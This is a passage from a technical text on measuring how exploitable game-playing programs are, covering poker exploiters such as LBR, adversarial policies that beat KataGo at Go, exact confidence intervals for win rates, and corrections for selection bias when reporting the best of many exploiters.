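
| Victim | Best response | LBR | Learned exploiter, 2020 | Learned exploiter, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 | 2.27 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 | 7.96 |

In the 2020 version, the text and the table's caption name different forms of hold'em for these figures. The later version names limit hold'em in both places, which fits the size of the figures. In no-limit, an always-calling player with 200 big blinds loses about 50 per hand, which makes the NashConv about 100. In limit, an exploiter can make only one bet or raise per round against such a player, so neither player can lose more than 7 big blinds in a hand.

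Between versions, the learned exploiter's winnings rose from 69% to 97% of the true value against the calling player but fell from 99% to 90% against the random player. The best-response values did not change, so a difference of several hundred mbb/h can come from the exploiter alone. Neither version gives confidence intervals for these results, but sampling error that large would be surprising in limit poker unless the evaluations were very short.

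### Weak exploiters and sampling error

The gap between a victim's exploitability and the reported average has two parts:

exploitability − sample average = (exploitability − exploiter's true average) + (exploiter's true average − sample average)

The first bracket is the exploiter's shortfall, which is never negative and does not change with the number of hands. The second is the sampling error, which is the only part a confidence interval accounts for. It can be positive or negative, and it typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of hands.

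LBR's results in limit hold'em are averages over 200,000 games, with standard errors below 0.03 big blinds. Against the random player, LBR fell short by 3.11 big blinds, over 100 times that limit, so nearly all of the gap comes from LBR itself rather than sampling error. LBR probably undervalues bets because it assumes the opponent won't fold in later rounds, and the random player often does.

Against the calling player, LBR was only 0.02 big blinds short, less than one standard error at the stated limit. The shortfall is most likely sampling error, and more games should bring the average closer to 2.33, because LBR's rule is optimal here. Each extra bet wins or loses a fixed amount at the showdown and leaves the exploiter free to bet again later, so the exploiter should bet whenever its chance of winning exceeds one half, as LBR does.

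In no-limit, LBR using the same rule against the same player won about 16 big blinds per hand less than it could have, because it went all-in early with chips it should have kept for later. The 95% interval was ±0.5. Playing four times as many hands would have halved this margin but left the shortfall of 16 unchanged.

The learned exploiter avoids this mistake. In no-limit with four actions, it won 49.7 big blinds per hand from the calling player without anyone telling it to wait. It also won 47.9 from a player that calls half the time and raises otherwise, nearly twice LBR's best result of 24.4 ± 0.6. The comparison is inexact because Lisý and Bowling's version of this player could raise by other amounts. A player that never folds can lose at most about 50 big blinds per hand, so both of the learned exploiter's results are close to the maximum. It did worse against a player that always raises,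 winning 77% of that maximum.

### Slumbot and the missing interval

The learned exploiter's success against simple players did not fully carry over to a strong program. Using four actions, it won 1,259 mbb/h from a reproduction of Slumbot. LBR won 522 and 763 in the settings that did not force it to wait, but its best result was 4,020 ± 115, more than three times the learned exploiter's. Timbers and colleagues attribute much of LBR's success to the hand-picked restriction on early bets. The reproduction may also differ from the Slumbot that LBR played, since Slumbot's author supplied the 2016 data files but combined them with newer code and a new configuration.

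The figure of 1,259 has no confidence interval. Its sign is hardly in doubt, because even with an SD of 24 big blinds per hand, about 1,400 hands would be enough for a 95% interval to exclude zero. The missing interval matters more when comparing the result with another exploiter's, because testing the difference requires a standard error for each. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, say that their exploiter wins significantly more from Slumbot. It searches a few moves ahead against the fixed victim and then assumes that both players will play perfectly for the rest of the game. Their table gives 95% intervals but lists the earlier result as "1259 ± ?".

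Variance reduction could let such comparisons use fewer hands. *OpenHoldem* notes that AIVAT works for LBR and for exploiters trained by reinforcement learning, since both play ordinary hands. But variance reduction would not make up for a weak exploiter. LBR's result can range from 619 to 5,062 mbb/h depending on its settings, so an evaluator with limited computing time will usually learn more from trying another exploiter than from narrowing an interval of ±117.

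### Exploiter tests in 2025 and 2026

LBR remains in use because it takes little computation. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) uses it for no-limit hold'em, where it took about 12 processor-hours per saved version of the program, compared with about 120 for playing Slumbot.

*PokaiTrainer* (2026) adapts the idea to Pokémon battles and reports the exploiter's win rate over 256 games with a 95% interval. A win rate of 50% would mean no exploitation, and near that rate the interval is about ±6 percentage points. If the exploiter's true win rate were 53%, a one-sided 5% test would detect its advantage only about a quarter of the time, so 256 games can reveal a large weakness but are too few to rule out a small one.

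The same paper calculates how much the exploiter gains per decision, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gain is 0.117 when the victim always plays its most probable move, but only 0.0004 when it picks moves at random according to its probabilities. These figures rely on the victim's own estimates of each move's value and may be wrong if those estimates are, so only the win rate from actual games provides a lower bound.

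*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against Solly, a program for the bidding game Liar's Poker. Every 5,000 training steps, each exploiter played 1,000 test rounds with its random exploration switched off, and the paper reports the average of the last ten tests. Against the more advanced versions of Solly, the average was about 0.25 units per round, which the paper rightly calls a lower bound. Averaging ten tests reduces noise, but the exploiter changes between tests, so the spread of the results reflects both sampling error and real changes in its strength. If the exploiter is still improving, the average understates its current strength.

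In small games, evaluators can avoid sampling error. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) follows every possible course of play in Leduc hold'em to calculate an agent's average winnings, so any gap between those winnings and the best response's must come from the agent's strategy.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) divides its agent's winnings in Leduc and an even smaller poker game by the best response's winnings. This makes results comparable across opponents, but the fraction becomes unstable when the best response wins almost nothing. The paper leaves out one near-equilibrium opponent because the best response to it wins only about 0.001 big blinds per hand. A sampling error of 0.01 big blinds per hand would change that fraction by 10, although its true value cannot exceed 1.

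Its 95% error bars cover variation between training runs started from different random seeds. They indicate how reliably the training method produces a good exploiter, which an interval from one exploiter's hands cannot do. One successful exploiter is enough to bound a victim's exploitability from below, even if most of the other training runs failed. The evaluator can freeze that exploiter, play new hands and calculate the lower confidence bound from those results.

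## Adversaries against KataGo: confidence intervals for wins and losses

A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so an evaluator estimates a win rate instead of average chips won. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White receives a few extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. Go has no cards, and both players see the whole board.

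Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, with exploiters they call adversaries. KataGo combines a neural network with search, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. They estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits.

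The first exploiter wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. It lost every game once KataGo's passing was restricted, so a second exploiter was trained against the restricted version. The second exploiter lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Both exploiters lose to human amateurs, so they do not beat KataGo by playing better Go.

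If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an exploiter with win rate p averages 2p − 1 per game. In Go, exploitability alone is a poor measure of a program's strength. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The two programs differ in how hard the weakness is to find, so Wang and colleagues also report how much computing power they used to train each exploiter. The ring exploiter took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the passing exploiter took 0.13%.

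### Why a few hundred games are enough

Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so that the average is the win rate p. A win lies 1 − p from this average and a loss lies p from it, so the variance is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The SD per game is therefore at most 0.5, and for an interval of ±5 percentage points the earlier formula gives at most

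n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.05)² ≈ 384 games.

Large edges reduce the number of games needed more than the limit on the variance does. In the poker example, the SD was about 260 times the edge of 50 mbb/h. An exploiter that wins 97% of its games is 47 percentage points above an even score, with an SD of only 17 points. If it won 51%, detecting its edge with 80% power in a one-sided test would take about 15,400 games.

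### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The usual 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when the win rate is close to 0 or 1. For 97 wins in 100 games, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 100) ≈ 1.7 percentage points, which gives an interval from 93.7% to 100.3%. The upper end is impossible, and the lower end, which matters more for an exploiter, is too high. If the true win rate were 93.7%, an exploiter would still win 97 or more games about 12% of the time, rather than the intended 2.5%.

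Wang and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works with the exact probabilities of wins and losses. For x wins in n games, the lower end L is the win rate at which x or more wins would happen 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(n, k) × Lᵏ × (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over k from x to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n games are wins. The upper end U is the win rate at which x or fewer wins would happen 2.5% of the time. It solves the same equation with U in place of L and the sum running from 0 to x. Statistical software does the calculation. With no wins the lower end is 0, and with no losses the upper end is 1.

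For 97 wins in 100 games, the confidence interval for the win rate runs from 91.5% to 99.4%. It extends further below 97% than above because the rate cannot exceed 100%. On the +1/−1 scale, the lower end corresponds to average winnings of 0.83 per game. If the games are independent and have the same win probability, intervals computed this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of evaluations.

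The normal interval is not guaranteed to contain the true win rate as often as its confidence level states. An exploiter with a true win rate of 99.5% has a 61% chance of winning all of its first 100 games. If it does, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%, which excludes the true rate. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the same 100 wins runs from 96.4% to 100%.

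The table shows the method applied to the main results of Wang and colleagues. KataGo's developer had trained the May 2023 network partly on ring positions.

| Exploiter | KataGo version | Visits | Wins / games | Win rate | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 2022 | no search | 1,047 / 1,048 | 99.9% | 99.5% to 100.0% |
| Ring | 2022, restricted passing | no search | 1,048 / 1,048 | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
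| Ring | 2022, restricted passing | 4,096 | 1,007 / 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3% to 96.9% |
| Ring | 2022 | 4,096 | 973 / 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1% to 98.2% |
| Ring | 2022 | 1 million | 41 / 50 | 82% | 68.6% to 91.4% |
| Ring | 2022 | 10 million | 36 / 50 | 72% | 57.5% to 83.8% |
| Ring | May 2023 | 1,600 | 0 / 400 | 0% | 0% to 0.9% |
| Ring, retrained | May 2023 | 4,096 | 188 / 400 | 47% | 42.0% to 52.0% |
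| Ring, retrained | May 2023 | 100,000 | 7 / 40 | 17.5% | 7.3% to 32.8% |

At 10 million visits, a single move can take over an hour on good consumer hardware, which makes large samples impractical. Fifty games were still enough to put the lower end of the confidence interval above 50%. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. The paper describes this as a win rate above 90%, which is true of those 15 games, but with so few games the interval for the long-run rate starts at 68%.

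The last two rows give no useful bound on exploitability, because a win rate below 50% means negative average winnings. They are still evidence of a weakness, because a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against a program this strong, and even 7 wins in 40 are far too many to be due to chance.

### When the exploiter never wins

After n games without a win, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the exploiter's win rate is the value of p at which n straight losses would happen 5% of the time:

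(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n. The passing exploiter lost all 1,600 of its games in one test against the restricted version of KataGo, so the 95% upper bound on its win rate there is about 0.19%. A two-sided interval puts only 2.5% in each tail, which changes the 3 to 3.7, so the table gives 0.9% after 400 losses instead of 0.75%.

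The rule also gives a lower bound on the win rate when the exploiter wins every game. Wang and colleagues mention a program that won all 20 of its games against top professionals, and give 83.16% as the 95% lower bound on its win rate. That figure is the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval. The one-sided 95% bound is 86.1%, close to the rule's estimate of 1 − 3/20, or 85%.

The upper bound applies only to the exploiter that played. The original ring exploiter won none of its 400 games against the May 2023 network at 1,600 visits. After further training against KataGo's newer networks, it won 47% of its games, even though the victim searched more than twice as much.

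*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) found the same pattern in later versions of KataGo. It tested three defences: adding hand-picked positions to KataGo's training, alternately training the victim and an exploiter for nine rounds, and using a vision transformer as the neural network. Its graphs show win rates with 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals.

| Victim | Exploiter | Visits | Exploiter's win rate |
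|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New exploit that does not use a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

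The separately trained exploiter used less than 5% of the computing power that went into its victim. It won 4% of its games at 4,096 visits, while another exploiter won 42% at 16 times as much search. An evaluator who ran only the first test might have thought the defence had nearly worked. At a win rate of 56%, it takes about 260 games for a 95% confidence interval to exclude 50%.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites a win rate above 97% against KataGo. That rate is for one exploiter playing the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. Retraining the exploiter for the newer network lowered its win rate against the 2022 network to 56%.

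### Repeated and related games

Games of Go differ only through the players' own random choices, whereas poker also has a new shuffle for each hand. KataGo can pick its move at random, favouring the moves its search visited most, and it evaluates randomly chosen rotations and reflections of the board. If an evaluator switches off all randomness in both agents, every game with the same colours will be identical, and a thousand games will contain only two different ones.

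One game with each colour then determines the exact win rate from the empty board, so the other 998 games add no information. That rate is a valid lower bound for that deterministic victim. If the exploiter won every game, the Clopper–Pearson interval would start at 99.6%, but the wins would not show that the exploit works after a different first move or on a computer whose timing changes the search.

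When the agents do choose at random, the games are independent as long as each one uses new random numbers. Two independent games may still turn out the same, just as two coin tosses may. The usual mistake is to reuse random seeds, so an evaluator should count the distinct games before calculating an interval:

1. Write each game as a list of moves, together with who played Black.
2. Rotate and reflect the list in all eight ways that map the board onto itself, and keep whichever version comes first alphabetically. This way, a rotated copy doesn't count as a new game.
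3. Count the different lists, and repeat the count using only the moves up to the decisive mistake.

The last count matters because games often continue long after the result is settled. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo could no longer save its ring after move 189, but play went on for another 109 moves. Two games could share the first 189 moves and differ only in later moves that did not affect the result.

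If there are too few distinct games, the evaluator can vary the openings, most safely by randomising only the exploiter's early moves. The exploiter is then still playing legal Go from the empty board, so its win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability, although unfamiliar openings may make the exploiter play worse. Choosing the victim's moves as well would change the game, because some of those openings may already be losing for the victim. Wang and colleagues make a similar objection to another 2022 attack on KataGo, which added two moves to the board. They argue that an attacker who can choose the opponent's moves could make it resign.

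The exploiter should play equally often with each colour. One simple exploiter, which plays random moves near the edge of the board, won 45% of its games as White when KataGo did not search. Exploiters of this kind almost never won as Black, because their wins usually depended on komi, so its win rate averaged over both colours would be only about 23%. The standard error of this average is half the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors for the two colours.

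Games that start from the same opening may also tend to end the same way. The evaluator can account for this by calculating a win rate for each opening, including both colours, and treating it as one observation. With G randomly chosen openings and the same number of games from each,

standard error = SD of the openings' win rates / √G

Suppose an exploiter wins 80% of 1,000 games, with 20 games from each of 50 openings. If the games were independent, the standard error of the win rate would be 1.3 percentage points. If every game from an opening had the same result, it would be about 5.7 points, because there would be only 50 independent observations. In general, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent games, where m is the number of games per opening and ρ is the correlation between two games from the same opening. With ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 games give the same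 precision as about 345 independent ones.

This formula fails if the exploiter wins every game, because the SD is then zero. Counting each of the 50 openings as a single win gives a cautious Clopper–Pearson lower bound of 92.9%.

### When the scoring rule decides the winner

An exploiter's win rate also depends on how the evaluator scores the final board. When people finish a game of Go, they agree which stones are "dead", meaning their owner could not save them, and remove those stones before counting. Most computer Go environments count the board without removing dead stones.

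In 2020, Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against a Go program they had built using the AlphaZero method, in which a program learns by playing itself. Even without search, the victim won every test game against two older programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The exploiter learned to beat the victim at every search setting they tried, though learning took longer when the victim searched more.

The exploiter played on until the board was almost full. The victim then passed, with a high predicted chance of winning, and the exploiter passed too, which ended the game. The exploiter's dead stones stayed on the board, so it won under the computer's scoring. Human players would have removed those stones and given the win to the victim. For the 2022 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues cite win rates of 90% without search and 65% at 800 visits.

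The paper's own passing exploiter relies on the same difference between scoring rules. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, giving the exploiter a win rate of 98.8%, with a confidence interval from 96.5% to 99.8%. After its final move, KataGo expected to win by about 135 points on average. Under human scoring, it would have won games like these. The choice of rule could therefore move the exploiter's win rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero, while the interval allows for an error of only a few percentage points.

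The exploit still reveals a real weakness under the rules Wang and colleagues used, because KataGo had trained with those rules and they had switched off its optional features for human-style play. But the result does not give a lower bound for games under human scoring. Rescoring the old games would show whether the exploit depends on the rule. The evaluator would need new games to measure the win rate under human scoring, since both players might choose different moves.

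Other settings can matter as much. Wang and colleagues announced the passing exploit in two 2022 workshop abstracts, both titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. Against KataGo with nearly superhuman search, one abstract reports a win rate above 50% and the other above 80%. When they repeated the tests with settings closer to match play, the exploiter won at most 8% of its games against KataGo at 16 visits and could not exploit it at 32 or more.

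Restricting KataGo's passing stopped this exploit but created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves next in a certain area loses stones there, so the right choice is to pass. The restricted version had to play and lost the stones. Another exploiter learned to set up such positions and consistently beat the restricted version, but it lost to ordinary KataGo. The ring exploiter beat both versions, and Wang and colleagues checked that none of its wins came from the passing trick.

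## Reporting the best of many exploiters

Training an exploiter involves chance, so the same method used against the same victim can produce a strong exploiter in one run and a weak one in the next. Researchers therefore often train several and report the best. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) with simulated robots playing simple sports, three years before the attacks on KataGo.

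The victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, while each exploiter trained for 20 million against one frozen victim. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a two-legged robot tries to run past a blocker to a finish line. The exploiter plays the blocker. It drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. The exploiter won 86% of its games, while the blocker from the victim's own self-play won 47%.

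Running and blocking may not be equally hard, so 50% is not the break-even point. The comparison with 47% is more useful. The blocker could gain 39 percentage points by changing its strategy, so the victim and its training partner were not in equilibrium.

### How the best was chosen

Gleave and colleagues trained five exploiters against each victim, changing only the random seed. For each victim, their summary gives only the best exploiter's win rate, measured over 1,000 games. They do not say which results they used to choose the best exploiter, or whether they played the 1,000 games before or after choosing it.

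In this case, reporting the best of the five exploiters inflates the win rate very little. At a win rate of 86%, the standard error over 1,000 games is 1.1 percentage points. Even if the five exploiters were equally good and the same games decided which one was best, its measured win rate would be only about 1.3 points too high on average. The training curves also show the median, lowest and highest of the five runs, so a reader can see how much the runs differed.

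Lisý and Bowling faced a similar choice with local best response (LBR), the poker exploiter that looks one action ahead. They tried four to six combinations of bet sizes and betting rounds against each competition program. Their lower bound of 3,180 mbb/h for all the programs comes from the best of the four combinations they tried against Act1. They measured its winnings on the same hands they used to choose it.

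Against Act1, the best setting won 3,302 mbb/h and the next best 2,597. The difference is more than seven standard errors, so the order is not due to luck. The results were closer against the 2014 version of Hyperborean, where LBR won 4,789 ± 156 mbb/h using only the bet sizes that Hyperborean planned with and 4,675 ± 152 using 56 sizes. That difference is only about one standard error if the two sets of hands were independent. If the two settings were equally good, the higher of the two results would be about 44 mbb/h too high on average.

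### Why the best result is too high

Suppose two exploiters both break even in the long run, and a short test gives each of them either +100 or −100 with equal chance. The better of the two results is +100 three times out of four and −100 otherwise, so it averages +50. The better result is therefore a biased estimate, even though each result is unbiased on its own.

In the same way, choosing the highest measured average favours exploiters whose sampling errors happen to be positive. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the expected maximum of the estimates is at least the maximum of their expected values:

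E[max(X₁, …, X_K)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[X_K])

The bias is largest when all the exploiters are equally good. The winner's error can never exceed the largest error among all K exploiters, and when their true averages are equal, the winner is always the one with the largest error. If the results are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error, then

bias = e × standard error

where e is the expected largest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 exploiters, e is about 1.87.

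If 20 equally good exploiters each play 10,000 hands against the victim, the standard deviations that Burch and colleagues measured give each estimated win rate a standard error of 130 mbb/h using chips won and 40 mbb/h using AIVAT. The exploiter with the highest estimate therefore looks better than it is by about 242 mbb/h using chips won and about 76 mbb/h using AIVAT. Professionals would consider even 76 mbb/h a sizable edge.

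| Equally good exploiters | Bias of the best, chips (mbb/h) | Bias of the best, AIVAT (mbb/h) | Chance that at least one ordinary 95% lower bound is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73 | 23 | 10% |
| 5 | 151 | 47 | 23% |
| 10 | 200 | 62 | 40% |
| 20 | 242 | 76 | 64% |
| 100 | 325 | 101 | 99% |

The last column follows from the meaning of a 95% lower bound. Each bound has a 95% chance of being below the true average, so all 20 are below with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%, and at least one is too high with probability 64%. When the exploiters are equally good and have the same standard error, the highest bound belongs to the exploiter with the best result, which is the one an evaluator would report. AIVAT makes the errors smaller but does not change the 64% probability.

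The coverage of a two-sided interval can hide the problem. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018), in *Inference on Winners*, found that the usual 95% interval for the best candidate has reasonable coverage with two candidates but can do much worse with ten or fifty. For equally good candidates, coverage is about 95% with two, 78% with ten and 28% with fifty. With two, the interval lies entirely above the true value about 4.9% of the time instead of 2.5%, but almost never lies entirely below it, so coverage stays near 95%. A lower bound fails only when it is above the true value, so its error rate roughly doubles.

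### When exploiters differ in strength

Exploiters are rarely all equally good. Suppose that the true averages of the 20 exploiters are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 130 mbb/h, the same as the standard error on chips. The best measured result is then about 343 mbb/h above the group's mean, but the chosen exploiter is only about 172 mbb/h better than the mean, and the other half is luck. With AIVAT, the best result is about 254 mbb/h above the mean, and about 232 mbb/h of that is real. Reducing the variance therefore leads to a better choice of exploiter as well as a smaller bias.

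The real share of the lead is

s² / (s² + standard error²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true averages. A method called empirical Bayes estimates s from the data and multiplies each exploiter's distance from the group mean by this share. This gives a more realistic estimate for the winner, but it is a poor basis for a lower bound. Berman and colleagues point out that the estimate of s is noisy with few candidates and that the correction can be too harsh on one that is far better than the rest. Andrews and colleagues add that the common version, which assumes normally distributed true values, generally removes the bias only if that assumption is right.

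### Choosing the strongest exploiter is legitimate

Exploitability is a maximum over all strategies, so the exploiter with the highest true average gives the tightest lower bound. An evaluator may therefore train a thousand exploiters and choose one by any method, including intuition.

The error comes from estimating the chosen exploiter's winnings from the same games used to select it. The harm depends on the gap between the exploiters' true strength and the victim's exploitability. Suppose a best response wins 3,000 mbb/h and 20 similar exploiters each have a true win rate of 1,000. A claimed lower bound of 1,030 is then too high for the chosen exploiter's win rate, but it is still a correct lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

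A victim that plays a perfect equilibrium has no such gap, because its exploitability is zero. Suppose 20 exploiters all break even against it. After 10,000 hands each, the best exploiter's measured chip winnings average about 242 mbb/h, and its ordinary 95% lower bound averages 242 − 1.645 × 130 ≈ 29 mbb/h. This bound has a 64% chance of being above zero, which would appear to prove a weakness that does not exist. Selection bias is therefore a greater concern when the victim plays better.

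Choosing the wrong exploiter is a different and safer kind of mistake. Berman and colleagues relate the two in a short identity, which for exploiters reads

measured result − true average of the chosen exploiter = (measured result − highest true average) + (highest true average − true average of the chosen exploiter)

The last bracketed term is called regret. It makes the eventual bound weaker than it could have been, but a bound on the chosen exploiter's true average is still valid.

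### Saved versions count as candidates too

An evaluator who trains only one exploiter may still be choosing among many, because training programs usually save versions of the exploiter (checkpoints) at regular intervals. The evaluator may then be tempted to report the checkpoint with the best test result. Neighbouring checkpoints often have nearly the same strength, which is close to the worst case for selection bias.

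Suppose an exploiter stops improving, and the evaluator tests 100 later checkpoints for 1,000 hands each. If winnings are measured in raw chips, each test has a standard error of 410 mbb/h, and the highest of the 100 results is about 1,030 mbb/h too high on average. With AIVAT, it is still about 320 mbb/h too high. If there are five training runs with 100 checkpoints each, the evaluator is choosing from 500 candidates.

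Testing every checkpoint on the same cards makes the choice fairer, because luck that affects all of them equally does not change their order. If the errors of any two results have correlation r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the bias of 1,030 falls to about 730. The shared luck remains in the winner's score as ordinary sampling error.

An evaluator can avoid choosing among exploiters by fixing a rule before training, such as testing only the last checkpoint. In their 2020 tests against chess and Go programs, Timbers and colleagues did no tuning because the experiments were too expensive. They report the first run in each experimental setting, apart from bug fixes, and further runs in chess gave similar results. For games with hidden information, they did tune the exploiter, changing one training setting at a time.

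Tuning doesn't by itself bias the final estimate. Gleave and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of training settings on two of their four games before settling on one. If they had then trained new exploiters with those settings and chosen one seed in advance, an ordinary confidence interval computed from that exploiter's games would have been valid.

### New games for the winner

The simplest remedy is to choose an exploiter, freeze it, and play new games that had no part in the choice. Its bound is then

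lower bound = average in the new games − 1.645 × standard error in the new games

The evaluator does not need to correct for the number of candidates, because the chosen exploiter is a single fixed strategy and its luck in the earlier games has no effect on the new ones.

Statisticians call this sample splitting, and Andrews and colleagues list two drawbacks. The evaluator chooses the winner using only part of the data, which makes the choice less reliable, and then leaves that part out when estimating the winner's value. These drawbacks are serious in a medical or economic trial, where new data may take years to collect, but much smaller for computer games. Gleave and colleagues needed only 1,000 games per pairing, so playing a second set for each winner would have added little to the work of training five exploiters.

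The new games must differ from the screening games in every respect that could have affected which exploiter was chosen. An exploiter may have won the screening test because the deals suited it, and reusing those deals or the same random seeds would repeat some of that luck.

If the final test is disappointing, the evaluator might test the runner-up on new games and report the better of the two results. The final tests then become another selection stage with two candidates. If the evaluator allows for two final tests from the start, each needs a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 1.645.

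Berman and colleagues also examine cross-fitting, which uses the data more fully. The evaluator divides the hands into two halves, chooses a winner on each half, scores it on the other half and averages the two scores. The halves may choose different exploiters, but this doesn't invalidate a lower bound, because neither exploiter can beat a best response on average. The standard error is harder to calculate because each half helps choose the exploiter that the other half scores.

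### Bounds that allow for every candidate

If new games are impossible, for instance because the victim is no longer available, the evaluator can widen all the bounds so that they are likely to be correct together. With K candidates, each bound gets an error rate of 5%/K. The chance that any of them is too high is then at most K × 5%/K = 5%, whether or not the results are independent. This is the Bonferroni correction. The multipliers are:

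| Candidates | Multiplier | Hands needed for the same margin, compared with one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | – |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 2.33 | 2.0 times |
| 20 | 2.81 | 2.9 times |
| 100 | 3.29 | 4.0 times |
| 500 | 3.72 | 5.1 times |

The evaluator can then report the highest of the K bounds:

lower bound = the largest value of (average − multiplier × standard error)

For 20 exploiters with 10,000 hands each, the margin rises from 214 to 364 mbb/h with raw chip winnings and from 67 to 114 mbb/h with AIVAT. The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates, so a generous count of everything the evaluator tried widens the margin only slightly. The bound is invalid if the count leaves out any candidate the evaluator tried.

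The Bonferroni correction treats candidates with almost no chance of winning the same as close competitors, which makes the interval wider than necessary. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) reduces this excess width with the zoom correction. For each possible value of the winner's true average, the method calculates how far behind the other candidates could plausibly be. A candidate far behind the leader uses almost none of the 5% error allowance, because it would have needed a very large error to win. The interval is almost the same as an ordinary one when the winner is far ahead, and it approaches the Bonferroni interval when all the candidates are close.

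### Inference on winners

Andrews and colleagues take another approach, asking how surprising the winner's result is, given that it won. Suppose the winner's measured average is x and the runner-up's is r, from independent hands. The winner's result must be above r, since otherwise the evaluator would not have chosen it. The 95% lower bound is the true average μ at which a result of x or more would happen 5% of the time among results above r:

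Q((x − μ)/SE) / Q((r − μ)/SE) = 0.05

Here SE is the winner's standard error, and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If the winner is far ahead, the denominator is close to 1, so the bound is approximately the ordinary x − 1.645 × SE. If the winner is barely ahead, the fraction falls slowly as μ decreases, so the bound can be very low.

With 20 equally good exploiters, the best result is typically only about half a standard error above the second best. With a lead of 0.46 standard errors, or 60 mbb/h on chips, the conditional bound is about 860 mbb/h below the winner's result, while the Bonferroni bound is 364 mbb/h below it. The two bounds are equal when the lead is 2.81 − 1.645 ≈ 1.16 standard errors, and the conditional bound is higher for larger leads.

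Andrews and colleagues also developed a hybrid method that starts with a wide simultaneous interval and applies the conditional calculation within it, so the result is never longer than the wide interval. In their simulations with 50 candidates, the hybrid interval had a shorter median length than the standard simultaneous interval in every case they considered.

The LBR results show how the methods compare in practice. Each figure is the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval for LBR's best setting. The intervals for the conditional method assume that hands are independent.

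| Method | Act1, four settings (mbb/h) | Hyperborean 2014, six settings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 3,180 | 4,633 |
| Bonferroni | 3,147 | 4,579 |
| Zoom correction | 3,176 | 4,613 |
| Conditional on winning | 3,180 | 4,555 |

The correction is small in every case because the samples are large and the exploiters win several big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling's claim covers all four competition programs at once, so a strict correction should account for all 21 combinations of program and setting. This lowers the common bound from 3,180 to about 3,113 mbb/h, which is still more than four times what a player loses by always folding.

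The conditional bound has a stronger guarantee than the Bonferroni and zoom bounds because it is valid among the evaluations in which a particular exploiter wins, while they are valid only on average over all possible winners. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* that the stronger guarantee is necessary when the question concerns a specific winner, such as a drug selected by a trial. An exploitability claim is about the victim, and the victim is equally exploitable whichever exploiter wins. An evaluator can therefore use a bound with the weaker guarantee, which is usually better when the top exploiters have similar winnings.

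Bakshi and colleagues propose choosing the winner partly at random, with probabilities that strongly favour the best results. This makes the conditional calculation more stable. In one of their simulations, the standard conditional intervals were almost six times as long as theirs. Keeping half the data for a final test gave intervals closer in length to theirs, but led to worse choices. Staged elimination reduces this problem when the candidates are exploiters, because the evaluator can decide which of them play the next hands.

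### Dropping weak exploiters early

An evaluator who tests all 20 exploiters equally spends many hands on ones that have no chance of being the best. In staged elimination, everyone plays a short first round, the weakest half drop out, and the survivors play longer rounds. For example, 100,000 screening hands could cover four rounds of 25,000:

1. Twenty exploiters play 1,250 hands each, and ten continue.
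2. Ten play 2,500 each, and five continue.
3. Five play 5,000 each, and two continue.
4. Two play 12,500 each, and the better one goes to the final test.

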